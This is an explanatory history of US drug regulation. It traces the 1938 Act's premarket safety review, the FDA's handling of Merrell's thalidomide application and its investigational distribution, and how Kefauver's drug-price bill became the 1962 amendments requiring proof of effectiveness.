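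Good evidence suggests that some law was coming anyway. Cavers says there was seldom reason to doubt it. The industries had many friends in Congress, but he explains that they also depended on their customers' goodwill. Killing the bill might have convinced the public that they had something to hide, and it would also have led to another campaign a few years later. Most of them therefore tried to narrow the bill. Without the elixir, they might well have succeeded, and nothing guaranteed when a law would pass. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy* notes that lawmakers came close to passing a bill in Roosevelt's first term, and the vote of June 1936 shows how easily a nearly finished bill could fail.

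The evidence for a public outcry over the bill is weaker. Cavers found only one front-page story about the bill in the *New York Times* in five years, which covered a disturbance in the Senate gallery in 1935. He searched the newspaper's index under "Food and Drugs", so he could have missed stories about the poisonings. But five months after the Act passed, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill. They should have been among the first to know it had passed if the deaths had made it famous.

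Daniel Carpenter's later book *Reputation and Power* gives the FDA a larger role. According to a former FDA employee's review in Asterisk, Carpenter argues that the agency and its allies in Congress drove the reform by shaping how people understood the crisis. On this account, the press at first paid little attention to the victims, who were mostly African-American men, and public sympathy grew after an official report drew attention to the death of a young white girl. About two-thirds of the dead were adults, so the officials who focused on a child were choosing the case most likely to move Congress.

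The review also says that before 1937 the FDA had already wanted authority to approve drugs. If so, it had failed to get that authority into any of the bills. Cavers says a general licensing system would have been politically impossible in 1933. Even after the Act passed, he doubted that anyone could yet solve the scientific and administrative problems of running one.

The deaths had their clearest effect on the new-drug clause. Cavers thought a law was coming in any case, but he calls the tragedy "directly responsible" for this part of it. He records no fight over the clause like those over apples and advertising. Congress also put it into force sooner than most of the Act, which took effect a year after Roosevelt signed it. The new-drug clause applied at once, as did the bans on dangerous drugs and injurious cosmetics.

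## How did the 1938 safety review work, and how did thalidomide test it?

The new-drug clause became section 505 of the U.S. Congress's *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938), where it fills less than two pages. It barred anyone from shipping a new drug across state lines until an application for it had become "effective". This term referred to the application's legal status, and the maker did not have to show that the drug worked. The Act gave the decisions to the Secretary of Agriculture, but in practice FDA staff reviewed the files. By 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA was part of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, but its reviewers still worked to the Act's deadlines.

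### Which drugs counted as new?

A drug counted as new if experts in drug safety did not generally recognise it as safe for the use described on its label. A familiar ingredient could therefore be part of a new drug if a maker mixed it with something untried, as Massengill had done with sulfanilamide. Drugs already on sale under the 1906 Act were exempt as long as their labels kept the same conditions of use.

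The definition also stopped a maker from avoiding an application by arguing that its own tests had persuaded experts the drug was safe. Even if they had, the drug stayed new under the Act until people had used it outside the tests "to a material extent or for a material time".

Section 505 provided no advance ruling on whether a drug was new, so a maker who skipped the application risked prosecution and seizure. A first offence carried up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $1,000, or both. For later offences, the maximums rose to three years and $10,000. The FDA could also seize the drug in any number of places, because the limit on multiple seizures applied only to misbranding. A court that condemned the stock had to order it destroyed.

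### How did an application take effect?

The maker had to file:

- full reports of the tests made to show whether the drug was safe
- a full list of the drug's components
- a full statement of its composition
- a description of the manufacturing methods, facilities and controls
- samples of the drug and its components, if the Secretary asked for them
- specimens of the proposed labelling

These papers would have put diethylene glycol in front of an FDA chemist before Massengill shipped a single bottle.

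After offering the maker a hearing, the Secretary had to refuse an application on any of four grounds. The first was that the maker had left out a reasonable method of testing for safety. The second was that the results showed the drug was unsafe, or failed to show that it was safe. The third was that the factory's controls were too poor to keep the drug pure and at a constant strength. The fourth was that the Secretary had too little information to decide. Massengill's chemist had taken small amounts of the elixir himself, which an examiner could have rejected as a test under the first ground. Because the second ground covered drugs that had not been shown to be safe, it moved the burden of proof from the government to the maker.

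Under the 1938 law, an application for a new drug took effect on the sixtieth day after filing unless the Secretary refused it or sent the maker a written notice postponing the date. He could postpone it to no later than 180 days after filing. If officials did nothing, the maker could start selling the drug. Senator Copeland's stricter bill, S. 3073, would have kept the drug off the market in that case.

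Doubt about a drug's safety was enough to keep it off the market, but stopping a drug was harder once its application had taken effect. The Secretary then had to again offer a hearing, and could suspend the application only if experience or new tests showed that the drug was unsafe or if the application contained an untrue statement of a material fact.

A maker had sixty days to appeal a refusal or suspension to a federal district court. The judge had to accept the Secretary's findings of fact if adequate evidence supported them, and any new evidence had to go to the Secretary first. The Secretary's order stayed in force during the appeal unless the court decided otherwise. The apple growers had fought this kind of limited review for years, but it became law for new drugs.

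The FDA sometimes stretched its safety powers to cover drugs that did not work. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* explains that when a deadly disease already had a proven treatment, the agency expected the maker of a new drug for it to show that the drug worked, because a worthless substitute was unsafe. That reasoning would have applied to Banbar, the weed extract that diabetics took instead of insulin, but it did not apply to a sleeping pill.

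The last subsection required the Secretary to exempt drugs "intended solely for investigational use" by experts qualified to investigate safety. Congress could hardly have avoided this investigational exemption, since a maker had to send a drug to doctors before it could report clinical tests. But the Act left the details to regulations. It did not limit how many doctors could receive a drug, require the maker to tell the FDA who they were, or require the doctors to tell patients that the drug was experimental.

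### The application for Kevadon

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Unlike barbiturates, the usual sleeping pills of the time, it apparently could not kill in an overdose. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. West Germans were taking a million doses a day by 1960, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that companies eventually sold it in 46 countries, and that in some it sold nearly as well as aspirin.

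The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati held the American licence for thalidomide and applied on 12 September 1960 to sell it as Kevadon. The FDA gave the file to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency six weeks earlier. In recollections the FDA later published, Kelsey said her supervisors wanted an easy case for a newcomer and expected no trouble from a sleeping pill. The agency then had only about a dozen medical officers reviewing new drugs, and several worked half-time.

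Three people examined the application, and all three found faults in it. Lee Geismar, the chemist, had trained in Germany and noticed mistakes in Merrell's translations of the German studies. Some of her questions about the chemistry were still open in January 1961. Jiro Oyama, the pharmacologist, thought the animal results looked good but raised a question about absorption. The animals absorbed very little of the drug, which might be the only reason large doses didn't harm them.

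Kelsey, who reviewed the studies in humans, remembered about thirty doctors' reports, many closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. She showed the application to her husband, a pharmacologist at the National Institutes of Health, who called one section "an interesting collection of meaningless pseudoscientific jargon". He also objected to the claim that thalidomide had no lethal dose, which he said was true of no other substance. John Swann, the FDA's historian, adds in *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that Merrell had supplied too little evidence about long-term use, though people might take a sedative for months.

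The application would have taken effect on 11 November 1960, but before then the FDA told Merrell that the application was incomplete. Unlike a formal refusal under section 505, this step required no hearing. The company had to supply what was missing and resubmit the application, which started a new sixty-day period. Reviewers had to list the deficiencies precisely. Staff got a reminder on the fifty-ninth day, but Kelsey thought it unfair to leave an application unread and then reject it at the last moment. She had heard that the agency once missed a deadline and let a drug through by accident.

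The repeated notices gave the reviewers far more time than the Act seemed to allow. If the FDA had treated the first application as complete, it could have postponed a decision only until 11 March 1961. It would then have had to let Merrell sell Kevadon or formally refuse the drug and perhaps defend the refusal in court. Instead, by UChicago Medicine's count, Kelsey turned the application down four times, and Merrell was on its fifth attempt when it gave up.

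Merrell had not expected this. According to Warsh (2018), the company had five tons of thalidomide in American warehouses. It also wanted to start selling the drug by Christmas, which Kelsey learned was the best season for sedatives. Joseph Murray, Merrell's contact with the FDA, visited, wrote and telephoned. Kelsey says in the University of Chicago Magazine's *Keeping watch* that the calls came as often as three times a week.

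### Nerve damage and the question about pregnancy

On 31 December 1960 the *British Medical Journal* published a letter from Leslie Florence, a doctor whose patients had taken thalidomide for between eight months and two years. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* lists their symptoms, which included tingling in the feet and later the hands, cold extremities, some unsteadiness and leg cramps at night. The symptoms eased when the patients stopped taking the drug. A simple sleeping pill should not have caused such damage, and Kelsey, who read the letter about a month later, thought some of it might be permanent.

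Merrell could have known about the nerve damage earlier. HeinOnline's *The Thalidomide Tragedy* (2026) points out that labels on the British version had warned of it since August 1960, a month before Merrell applied to the FDA. Murray told Kelsey that he had learned of it from the same letter she had read, but he spoke to her several times and didn't mention it until she asked. The FDA later investigated whether Merrell had been negligent but, as Kelsey remembered it, could not establish anything.

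In May 1961 Kelsey wrote to Murray that the applicant had to prove the drug safe, and complained that he had not been forthright about the nerve damage. Murray telephoned her superior, Ralph Smith, called the letter "somewhat libelous" and asked whether the agency might reconsider it. Smith supported Kelsey. Murray also travelled to Europe and reported that the nerve damage was not very serious and perhaps came from a poor diet. The FDA asked for documents and told Merrell to question the American doctors who were testing the drug. These inquiries turned up several more cases.

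The nerve damage led Kelsey and her colleagues to ask about pregnancy, since a drug that could injure an adult's nerves within a few months might also harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. During the war she had studied how drugs affected pregnant animals and their embryos, and the subject was attracting new attention. Doctors had discovered that chloramphenicol, an antibiotic, could poison very small babies because their livers could not break it down. Hormones given to prevent miscarriage had partly masculinised some baby girls.

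Merrell had studied only women in late pregnancy. It would not run another study, but it offered to add a label warning that the drug's safety in pregnancy was unknown. In September 1961 it brought its clinical investigators to Washington to argue its case. By Kelsey's account, the investigators stopped criticising the FDA when someone asked whether thalidomide was safe in pregnancy, because they realised they had no data. Murray replied that so many people had used the drug that any problem would already have appeared.

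### The news from Germany

Doctors in West Germany were by then seeing many babies with phocomelia, a rare condition in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing, so that a hand may grow directly from the shoulder. Widukind Lenz, a paediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents and their doctors. About a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide, and the figure rose to half when Lenz asked about the drug by name. He told Grünenthal on 15 November 1961 that he suspected the drug, and announced his suspicion at a medical meeting five days later. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, had independently reached the same conclusion.

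Grünenthal withdrew the drug on 27 November, according to MDDUS's *Saving Marilyn*. Murray passed the news to Kelsey on 30 November. Kelsey later admitted she was very surprised. Her objections had been theoretical, and she had not been thinking of missing arms and legs. Merrell stopped its trials but kept its application open while it waited for more evidence. It withdrew the application on 8 March 1962, almost 18 months after filing it.

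Another German doctor, H. Weicker, had come close to identifying the cause. He asked American medical centres whether they had seen an increase in these deformities, and only one, in Cincinnati, reported cases. Kelsey said that a letter from Grünenthal had given Weicker the false impression that thalidomide was on the American market. He reasoned that if the drug were the cause, there would be cases all over the country, so he discounted the Cincinnati babies. The drug was not on sale in the United States, but Merrell, whose headquarters were in Cincinnati, had been giving it away.

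### Merrell's "investigation"

Merrell had used the investigational exemption to send Kevadon to more than 1,200 doctors. It gave them about 2.5 million tablets, according to Tantibanchachai, and they passed these on to about 20,000 patients. Some of the doctors ran real studies, and Merrell reported their findings to the FDA. Salesmen told the others that the drug was about to be approved and that they need not bother much with records. An internal FDA memo of October 1962, quoted in *The True Story of Thalidomide in the US*, described the distribution as "a physician's sample promotion scheme rather than a bonafide investigational program".

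Such schemes were common. Clarke notes in *50 Years Ago*, an article for the FDA, that drug makers routinely sent doctors new medicines to try on their patients. Massengill had sent samples of its elixir in much the same way. The 1938 Act stopped companies from selling a drug before review, but it still let them give the drug away if they called the recipients investigators.

The FDA did not know how far the drug had spread. When Kelsey asked for the names of doctors testing Kevadon, Merrell listed thirty or forty. She had asked about doctors whose patients had taken the drug for several months, and she thought this wording had given the company an excuse. In December 1961 Merrell sent warning letters to the 37 doctors named in its application, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*. Kelsey assumed that no other doctors had it.

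In March 1962 Merrell mentioned in a letter that it had sent a second warning to all the doctors who had received the drug, which suggested that some had not received the first. On 6 April Kelsey and a colleague visited Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University who had just spent six weeks examining affected children in Germany. Taussig's photographs and case histories convinced them that the drug had harmed the children. Five days later the FDA demanded a complete list of these doctors from Merrell, and on 25 April it received more than a thousand names.

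The company reported on 20 July that its recall was complete, nearly eight months after Grünenthal had withdrawn the drug. The FDA had recovered most of the elixir within weeks in 1937, but in 1962 it did not ask for a full list of doctors until April. By then many doctors could not say which patients had taken the pills. Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us* reports that FDA staff interviewed the doctors that summer and found that more than a third had not tried to contact their patients.

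Many patients did not know they were part of an experiment. At a Senate hearing in August, Jacob Javits of New York asked the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, whether a doctor could give someone a highly experimental drug without consent. Larrick said it was up to the doctor. New rules on drug trials, which took effect in 1963, addressed both the lack of consent and the secret distribution.

### How many people were harmed?

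The official American figures changed several times. On 30 July 1962 the FDA counted 1,229 doctors, a total later raised to 1,267. An announcement on 7 August put the number of patients at more than 15,000 and reported no deformed babies born to women who had taken the drug. Later that month the FDA raised the number of patients to nearly 20,000, of whom 3,760 were women of childbearing age and 624 were pregnant (some accounts still give an earlier figure of 207). By then the agency had also found three abnormal births, but it doubted that thalidomide had caused one of them because the mother had taken it late in pregnancy.

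Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster*, published that August, attributed all half-dozen known American cases to pills from abroad. The FDA's final count was 17. Kelsey linked ten of these to Merrell's pills and the rest to pills obtained overseas, although other accounts split the total almost equally between the two sources.

The true number was probably higher. Jennifer Vanderbes, who wrote a book about the American victims, estimates that about 100 survivors are still alive, which leaves out those who were stillborn or died young. One survivor, Jean Grover, was born in Cincinnati in 1962 and grew up believing that thalidomide had never reached the country. Her mother remembered taking only some pills from her doctor, which she thought were vitamins. About five babies with similar limbs were born at the same hospital that year. Phocomelia is so rare that chance is unlikely to explain these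 cases, but Grover cannot prove what her mother took because nobody kept the records. Kelsey doubted that there were many more cases than the official 17 and noted that such deformities also have other causes, so any figure based on survivors' injuries is uncertain too.

Smith, Kline & French may also have run an earlier American trial, in 1956–57. Scientific American reported that plaintiffs who sued several drug companies in Philadelphia in 2011 cited an FDA memo about the study. It allegedly involved 875 people, including pregnant women, and at least one deformed baby.

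Estimates of the worldwide harm also vary. UChicago Medicine gives roughly 8,000 affected births and another 5,000 to 7,000 possible deaths in the womb. Swann gives 8,000 to 10,000 cases, while *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany* gives at least 10,000, about half of them in West Germany. The drug also damaged eyes, ears, hearts and other organs, so the total depends partly on which injuries a researcher includes. Nobody can work out how often the drug caused harm because, as *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* notes, nobody will ever know how many women took it.

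### The law, the reviewers and luck

Senator Hubert Humphrey said in July 1962 that the United States had kept thalidomide off the market "by chance" (*Senate Hearing on Thalidomide Called by Sen. Humphrey*). Swann credits the FDA and its medical officers for standing their ground. Both explanations are partly true, but neither luck nor firmness would have mattered without the 1938 Act. Under the 1906 law, Merrell could have started selling Kevadon whenever it liked. The 1938 Act let the FDA demand evidence first, and it allowed Kelsey to object without proving that the drug was dangerous. She could not have proved that before November 1961.

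The Act did not guarantee the result. Canada also approved thalidomide, and Merrell sold Kevadon there for almost a year until the Canadian authorities asked it to stop. Taussig believed that the drug could have passed under the American law too, since companies did not have to test drugs on pregnant animals. An application also took effect automatically unless the reviewers objected in time, so missing the deadline after any submission would have let the drug onto the market. If the first application had taken effect in November 1960, Americans would have been buying the drug for a year before Grünenthal withdrew it.

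Newspapers made Kelsey a national heroine in July 1962, but she always described the review as a team effort, and Warsh agrees. Geismar and Oyama had found problems of their own, and Smith supported her against the company. Even a less careful medical officer would probably have returned the first application, because the chemist's objections alone could hold it up. Kelsey's own contribution mattered more from February 1961, when she noticed the letter about nerve damage, and later, when she and her colleagues pressed the question about pregnancy.

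Even so, the review might well have ended in approval. By the autumn of 1961 Merrell had agreed to warnings about nerve damage and pregnancy, and the FDA had accepted similar disclaimers for other drugs. Kelsey thought the company had prepared its application carelessly because it expected no difficulty, and a better application might have been approved months before Lenz spoke. The FDA had asked Merrell for case histories of women who had taken thalidomide throughout pregnancy. The company never supplied them, although FDA records later showed that one of Merrell's own investigators had delivered deformed babies.

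## How did a bill about drug prices lead to the 1962 amendments?

In late 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, began hearings on why prescription drugs cost so much. His Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly had been investigating the drug industry for most of a year when Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. The hearings led to a law in October 1962 that required companies to prove that new drugs worked, but did very little about prices.

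### What the hearings found

Kefauver suspected the industry of "administered pricing", in which a few large companies set prices and competition fails to push them down. AIHP's *Remembering Pharmacy's Past* notes that he had already found the practice in other industries. Antibiotics seemed to fit the pattern. Wilkening (2021) reports that for almost a decade different manufacturers charged the same $5.10 for sixteen tablets of their broad-spectrum antibiotics, and that these prices first fell after the hearings. The country had about 1,300 drug makers, but 22 companies dominated the business.

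Patents kept rivals out for 17 years, and brand names protected a company's sales for longer. Outside hospitals, doctors prescribed almost every medicine by its brand name rather than its generic name, which any maker can use. Laws against substitution stopped pharmacists from supplying a cheaper equivalent. Patients could not shop around. As Kefauver put it, "he who orders does not buy and he who buys does not order."

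Witnesses soon raised other problems. According to Swann at the FDA, a former drug-company executive criticised the industry's advertising and added that some of the products did not work. Swann also describes an advertisement for nitroglycerin, a heart medicine, that cited a favourable article in the AMA's journal, but the article was about a different form of the drug from the one the company was selling.

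The hearings embarrassed the FDA too. Winton Rankin, an assistant to the commissioner at the time of the hearings, said in an oral history interview, the National Library of Medicine's *Winton Rankin* (1974), that the agency had known companies were lying to doctors but had assumed doctors were too clever to be misled. Kefauver also used his subpoena power to find out how much Henry Welch, a senior FDA scientist, was earning from outside work for medical magazines. Welch had refused to tell his superiors. Rankin and two colleagues had urged Commissioner George Larrick to make Welch answer or leave, but Larrick believed good scientists needed freedom from close supervision.

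### What Kefauver proposed

Before introducing a bill, Kefauver took his staff to Larrick's office and asked what the FDA wanted in a new drug law. Larrick gave him several suggestions. Rankin, who attended, remembered the agency's attitude as "Let's humor the gentleman and he'll go away eventually." He expected nothing to come of the meeting, because other committees normally handled food and drug law. He thought Kefauver was looking for a way to get his price measures through Congress.

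Kefauver introduced S. 1552 on 12 April 1961. As his subcommittee developed it, the bill combined measures against high prices with several that the FDA wanted:

- After three years, the owner of a drug patent would have to let other companies make the drug in return for royalties.
- Some drugs would have to pass a new test before their makers could patent them.
- Companies would have to file their agreements about drug patents with the Patent Office.
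- A manufacturer would need a government licence for each drug it made at each plant.
- Labels and advertisements would have to show a drug's generic name in letters as large as its trade name.
- The maker of a new drug would have to show that it was effective as well as safe.

The plant licences were meant partly to lower prices, because doctors would be more willing to prescribe the cheapest version of a drug if they could trust every factory that made it.

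### How the bill lost its price measures

The Kennedy administration had other priorities in 1961. Wilbur Cohen managed legislation for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, which included the FDA, and he was busy with bills on schools and on medical insurance for the elderly. In another oral history, the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), he recalled that drug patents were then "problem number 37". His superior, Secretary Abraham Ribicoff, told Kefauver's subcommittee in September 1961 that the department supported its aims but not its bill.

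The subcommittee approved a revised bill on 8 March 1962 and sent it to the full Judiciary Committee, chaired by James Eastland of Mississippi. The committee referred the patent clauses to its patents subcommittee, which held back two of them and asked for changes to the third. Some time that spring, Kennedy told Cohen to work out a compromise on patents with Kefauver. Cohen answered that this would not win any extra votes from opponents such as Everett Dirksen and Roman Hruska. "Unless you order me to do it, I am not going to do it," he recalled telling the president, and Kennedy didn't order him to.

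The department was also drafting its own bill, in what Rankin called a considerable rush to get ahead of Kefauver. Oren Harris, an Arkansas Democrat whose House committee handled food and drug law, introduced the bill in May.

Cohen had concluded that S. 1552 would never leave Eastland's committee if the drug industry organised against it. Around the end of May, Eastland promised to accept any deal Cohen could reach with a group of men waiting in the next room. The most important were a lawyer for the committee's Republicans and Lloyd Cutler, who represented the drug companies. Cohen preferred to bargain with Cutler in person because he expected Dirksen and Hruska to consult the companies anyway. He left out Kefauver and his staff because he thought they would refuse to compromise. On 8 June he sent his assistant, Jerome Sonosky, to another meeting.

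Dirksen then offered twelve amendments that Kefauver had never seen. Kefauver telephoned Cohen, who said he knew nothing about them, and then denounced a "secret meeting" on the Senate floor. Eastland replied that high officials in the department supported the changes. Later in June, Ribicoff told Harris's committee that the department did not support them. In an interview eleven years later, Cohen recalled negotiating the amendments himself, and could only guess that Kefauver had pressured someone. But he was defending his own conduct, and he no longer remembered what the amendments said. Richard McFadyen, the historian who interviewed him, thought they had more or less gutted the bill.

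In August, Eastland and Kefauver explained the changes in Senate speeches printed in the Congressional Record (1962). The table shows what had happened to the main price measures by then.

| Kefauver's proposal | What the Senate bill contained | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licensing of patented drugs | Nothing | It would discourage companies from risking money on research |
| A new test for patenting some drugs | Advice on drugs from the department to the Patent Office | The test raised too many technical questions |
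| Filing of drug patent agreements | Nothing | Any such rule should cover all industries |
| A licence for each drug at each plant | Registration, inspection every two years and manufacturing standards | Licences were unnecessary and inadvisable |
| Generic name as large as the trade name | Generic name at least half as large | Trademarks encouraged quality, and some generic names were very long |

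The FDA had its own doubts about plant licences. Its lawyer, William Goodrich, argued that officials would rarely use a power that could put a company out of business. Makers of vaccines and similar products already needed licences, and he said the government had never closed a firm by withdrawing one. He suggested manufacturing standards instead, which would let the FDA seize a badly made drug without shutting down its maker. Cohen also favoured them. He had read the history of the 1938 Act and was looking for a change that would still matter decades later. The industry didn't object, and TIME thought the leading companies' standards were already high.

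Nobody in the administration fought hard for the patent clauses. The FDA had maintained for more than fifty years that prices were not its business, and Rankin considered patents outside its work. He and his colleagues also dismissed the clauses on generic names as "hog-wash", though he later decided that the names did influence what doctors prescribed.

### How thalidomide revived the bill

Kefauver's staff knew that Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the American market. A few newspapers had reported the birth defects that spring, after Helen Taussig described them to Congress, but the story had faded. According to Swann, Kefauver and his staff gave Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, which put it on the front page. EBSCO's *Thalidomide Tragedy Prompts Passage of the Kefauver-Harris Amendment* dates the first national coverage to 15 July 1962. Kefauver's office already had a reputation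 for using the press this way. Kennedy had barred the subcommittee's economist, John Blair, from the White House because he believed Blair had leaked details of a presidential message to a columnist.

The Judiciary Committee had nearly finished its work and sent the weakened bill to the Senate four days after the story appeared, but by then the politics had changed. At a press conference in August, Kennedy warned Americans that they might still have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets. On 3 August he sent Eastland seven amendments with a covering letter, *Letter to the Chairman, Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Kennedy, 1962). He wrote that he wanted to assure Americans that every drug on the market was "safe and effective for its intended use". He also asked that promotion be honest and describe a drug's bad effects, and that factories be inspected and have adequate controls.

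Cohen helped prepare the seven amendments but didn't think they were very important in themselves. He saw them as a conciliatory gesture that let every side say the bill was now acceptable. But they tightened several sections that the June amendments had loosened. Eastland's committee began work on them on 6 August and unanimously approved a revised bill two weeks later.

The revised bill ended the rule that an application took effect if the FDA failed to act in time. Kefauver told the Senate that this rule had let harmful drugs onto the market before the FDA could examine them properly. Some had caused cataracts, blood disorders, kidney disease and death. The bill also let the Secretary suspend sales of a drug immediately if it posed an imminent hazard. Kefauver said his original bill had been stronger in most respects, but he endorsed this one and urged the Senate to pass it at once, which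 it did that month.

In the House, the industry had campaigned against new controls even before the newspaper story. Eugene Beesley, who chaired the board of the manufacturers' association, told Harris's committee that people could die if regulation needlessly delayed a lifesaving drug, according to the Cry Wolf Project's *Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 Quotes*. Representative Arthur Younger of California later tried and failed to remove the sections on advertising, so control of prescription drug advertising moved from the Federal Trade Commission to the FDA, 24 years after Congress had refused to transfer it.

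Cohen had to negotiate every Senate compromise with Harris's more conservative committee in mind, which gave him another reason not to fight for the patent clauses. Harris's bill also supplied much of the law's wording. Rankin recalled that Congress adopted large parts of the department's draft without significant change, and he thought the department's lawyers had written a much better bill than Kefauver's staff. FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* also credits the agency with drafting the provisions meant to prevent another thalidomide.

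The House approved the final text 347 to 0 on 4 October, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*. The Senate vote was also unanimous. Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments of 1962, often called the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, on 10 October and gave Kefauver one of the pens. Kelsey and Larrick attended the signing.

TIME said that month that drug prices were not expected to fall and that some might rise by a few cents. Kefauver was more hopeful. He had told the Senate that larger generic names on labels would lead doctors to prescribe cheaper versions of unpatented drugs. He said Connecticut had already saved hundreds of thousands of dollars by buying drugs under their generic names. But patented drugs had no cheaper versions, and the law did not change that.

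### Why did a safety disaster lead to proof of effectiveness?

Thalidomide was dangerous, and proving that it worked as a sedative would not have helped its victims. Rankin said the episode "didn't have to do with efficacy at all", but he was certain that it had put the effectiveness clause into law.

Congress passed the clause largely because it was already in the bill. In August 1962 members wanted to act within weeks, and S. 1552 had been through more than a year of hearings and bargaining. Cohen pointed out that they could have passed a narrow bill against thalidomide. They passed a broad one because the earlier negotiations had produced a version that most sides could accept. Rankin thought a law this complicated would normally take five to ten years, and that without Kefauver's hearings Congress might have passed a weaker one towards the end of the 1960s.

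The original bill contained patent clauses as well as the requirement for proof of effectiveness, but the patent clauses were dropped, and public anger over thalidomide did not bring them back. The effectiveness requirement faced much less organised opposition. Cohen remembered no disagreement about it at all, even from the drug companies. His account probably makes the negotiations sound too friendly, since Eastland was still reminding the Senate in August that most experts had often been wrong when they first condemned a new drug. But the industry's main fight was over patents and licences, and by August it had won.

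The FDA had also asked for the effectiveness clause. Some of its own doctors opposed it because they doubted that a government agency could judge whether a drug worked, but some outside physicians strongly supported it. Lehnhard lists ten defects that the FDA saw in the 1938 Act, starting with the lack of a rule on effectiveness. Larrick presented that list to Congress in 1964, after the law had changed, so it may not show what the agency most wanted beforehand. Rankin's memory of the dispute with the FDA's doctors is better evidence because it concerns a choice the agency made when nobody expected the clause to pass.

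Another argument was that regulators could not judge safety without considering benefit. The FDA already reasoned this way about drugs for deadly diseases. Larrick explained in 1964 that many drugs were so dangerous that the agency could allow them only because they saved lives or did some other great good. Kefauver wanted the same reasoning applied to every new drug, including harmless ones that might displace a proven treatment.

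This argument fits only part of the thalidomide case. Patients might reasonably accept nerve damage from a drug that could save their lives, but not from a sleeping pill. The argument doesn't fit the birth defects, because nobody at the FDA knew about them until Merrell's application was more than a year old. Even excellent trials showing that thalidomide helped people sleep could have included no women in early pregnancy.

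The new rules on experimental drugs were a more direct response to what Merrell had done. The FDA could have written some of them earlier. Eastland told the Senate that the 1938 Act already let the agency require records and reports from companies testing new drugs, and that the FDA had recently issued regulations on the subject. Congress added explicit authority because Kennedy had asked for it.

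Lehnhard notes that in 1962, as in 1938, a drug bill was already before Congress when a disaster made members eager to pass one, and they added provisions aimed at that disaster. The addition in 1938, a safety review before sale, became the most important part of that law, whereas the most important part of the 1962 law was a clause Kefauver had introduced more than a year before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

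## What did proof of effectiveness require, and how was it enforced?

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* (Public Law 87-781) mostly replace wording in the 1938 Act. Makers of new drugs had to prove effectiveness from the day Kennedy signed the law. It was much harder to apply the same test to the thousands of drugs that the FDA had already let onto the market after checking only their safety. The agency began that work in 1966 and has still not quite finished.

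### What counted as proof?

Congress redefined a new drug as one that experts did not generally recognise as "safe and effective", and required makers to report tests of both. It also added two grounds for refusing an application: a label that was false or misleading in any detail, and a lack of "substantial evidence" that the drug would have the effect its label claimed.

Congress defined substantial evidence as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations", by experts with the training and experience to evaluate the drug. Such experts had to be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the results that the drug would work as labelled.

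Clinical investigations are studies in patients, so a maker could not rely on animal tests alone. A controlled study compares the patients who take a drug with another group. Suppose 60 of 100 people with insomnia sleep better within a week of starting a new sleeping pill, but so do 55 of 100 similar people who take a dummy pill. The drug may have helped about five people, and even that difference could easily be due to chance. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for drug companies, lists three influences that a trial must separate from the drug's own effect: changes in the disease that happen without treatment, patients' responses to the mere fact of being treated, and bias in observers.

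Doctors' testimonials, which made up much of Merrell's file on thalidomide, cannot rule out other explanations for a patient's improvement. FDA regulations now accept comparisons with a placebo, another dose, no treatment, an established drug, or patients from outside the trial. The agency generally finds the evidence strong if a trial assigns patients to groups at random and those on the new drug do better.

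Congress gave drug makers some leeway. A drug had to do what its label claimed, but it didn't have to work better than older drugs. The law required only that qualified experts could reasonably conclude that the drug worked, so a maker did not have to convince most of the profession. This partly addressed Senator Eastland's worry that experts had often been wrong about new drugs. Congress did not say how many trials a maker needed or how large the effect had to be. The FDA took the plural "investigations" in the law to mean at least two trials, and it now also expects an effect that matters to patients.

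### From a deadline to a required yes

The 1962 law replaced premarket notification with premarket approval, so silence from the FDA no longer let a maker start selling. The law still set deadlines, but if officials missed one, the drug stayed off the market. Within 180 days of filing, the Secretary had to approve the drug or offer the maker a hearing on whether it could be approved. A maker who wanted the hearing had thirty days to ask for it, and the hearing had to begin within ninety days after that. The Secretary then had to decide within ninety days of the date for final written arguments. Appeals now went to a federal appeals court instead of a district court.

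The Secretary and the maker could also agree to extend the 180 days. In *The Drug Regulation Act*, a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Ascik (1978) writes that makers almost always agreed when the FDA asked, and that the delay could last months or even years. Some complained that they heard nothing useful until the period was nearly over, when the FDA told them the application was defective and the process began again. Ascik was arguing against the 1962 law and repeats these complaints without testing them. But he is right that makers had an incentive to agree, since a company that declined an extension risked a formal refusal of its drug.

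### Trials and consent

After Merrell's mass distribution of thalidomide, Congress listed conditions that the Secretary could attach to the investigational exemption. Before any test on people, the Secretary could require the company to submit animal tests and other laboratory results good enough to justify the human test. The Secretary could also require each doctor to sign an agreement to supervise the patients personally and not pass the drug to anyone else, and require the company to keep records of the results and report them to the FDA.

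These conditions were at the Secretary's discretion, but the rule on consent was compulsory. Doctors had to certify to the company that they would tell patients, including those in the comparison group, that the drug was experimental, and would obtain their consent. The law allowed doctors to make an exception, on their professional judgment alone, if they thought this was "not feasible" or contrary to the patient's best interests.

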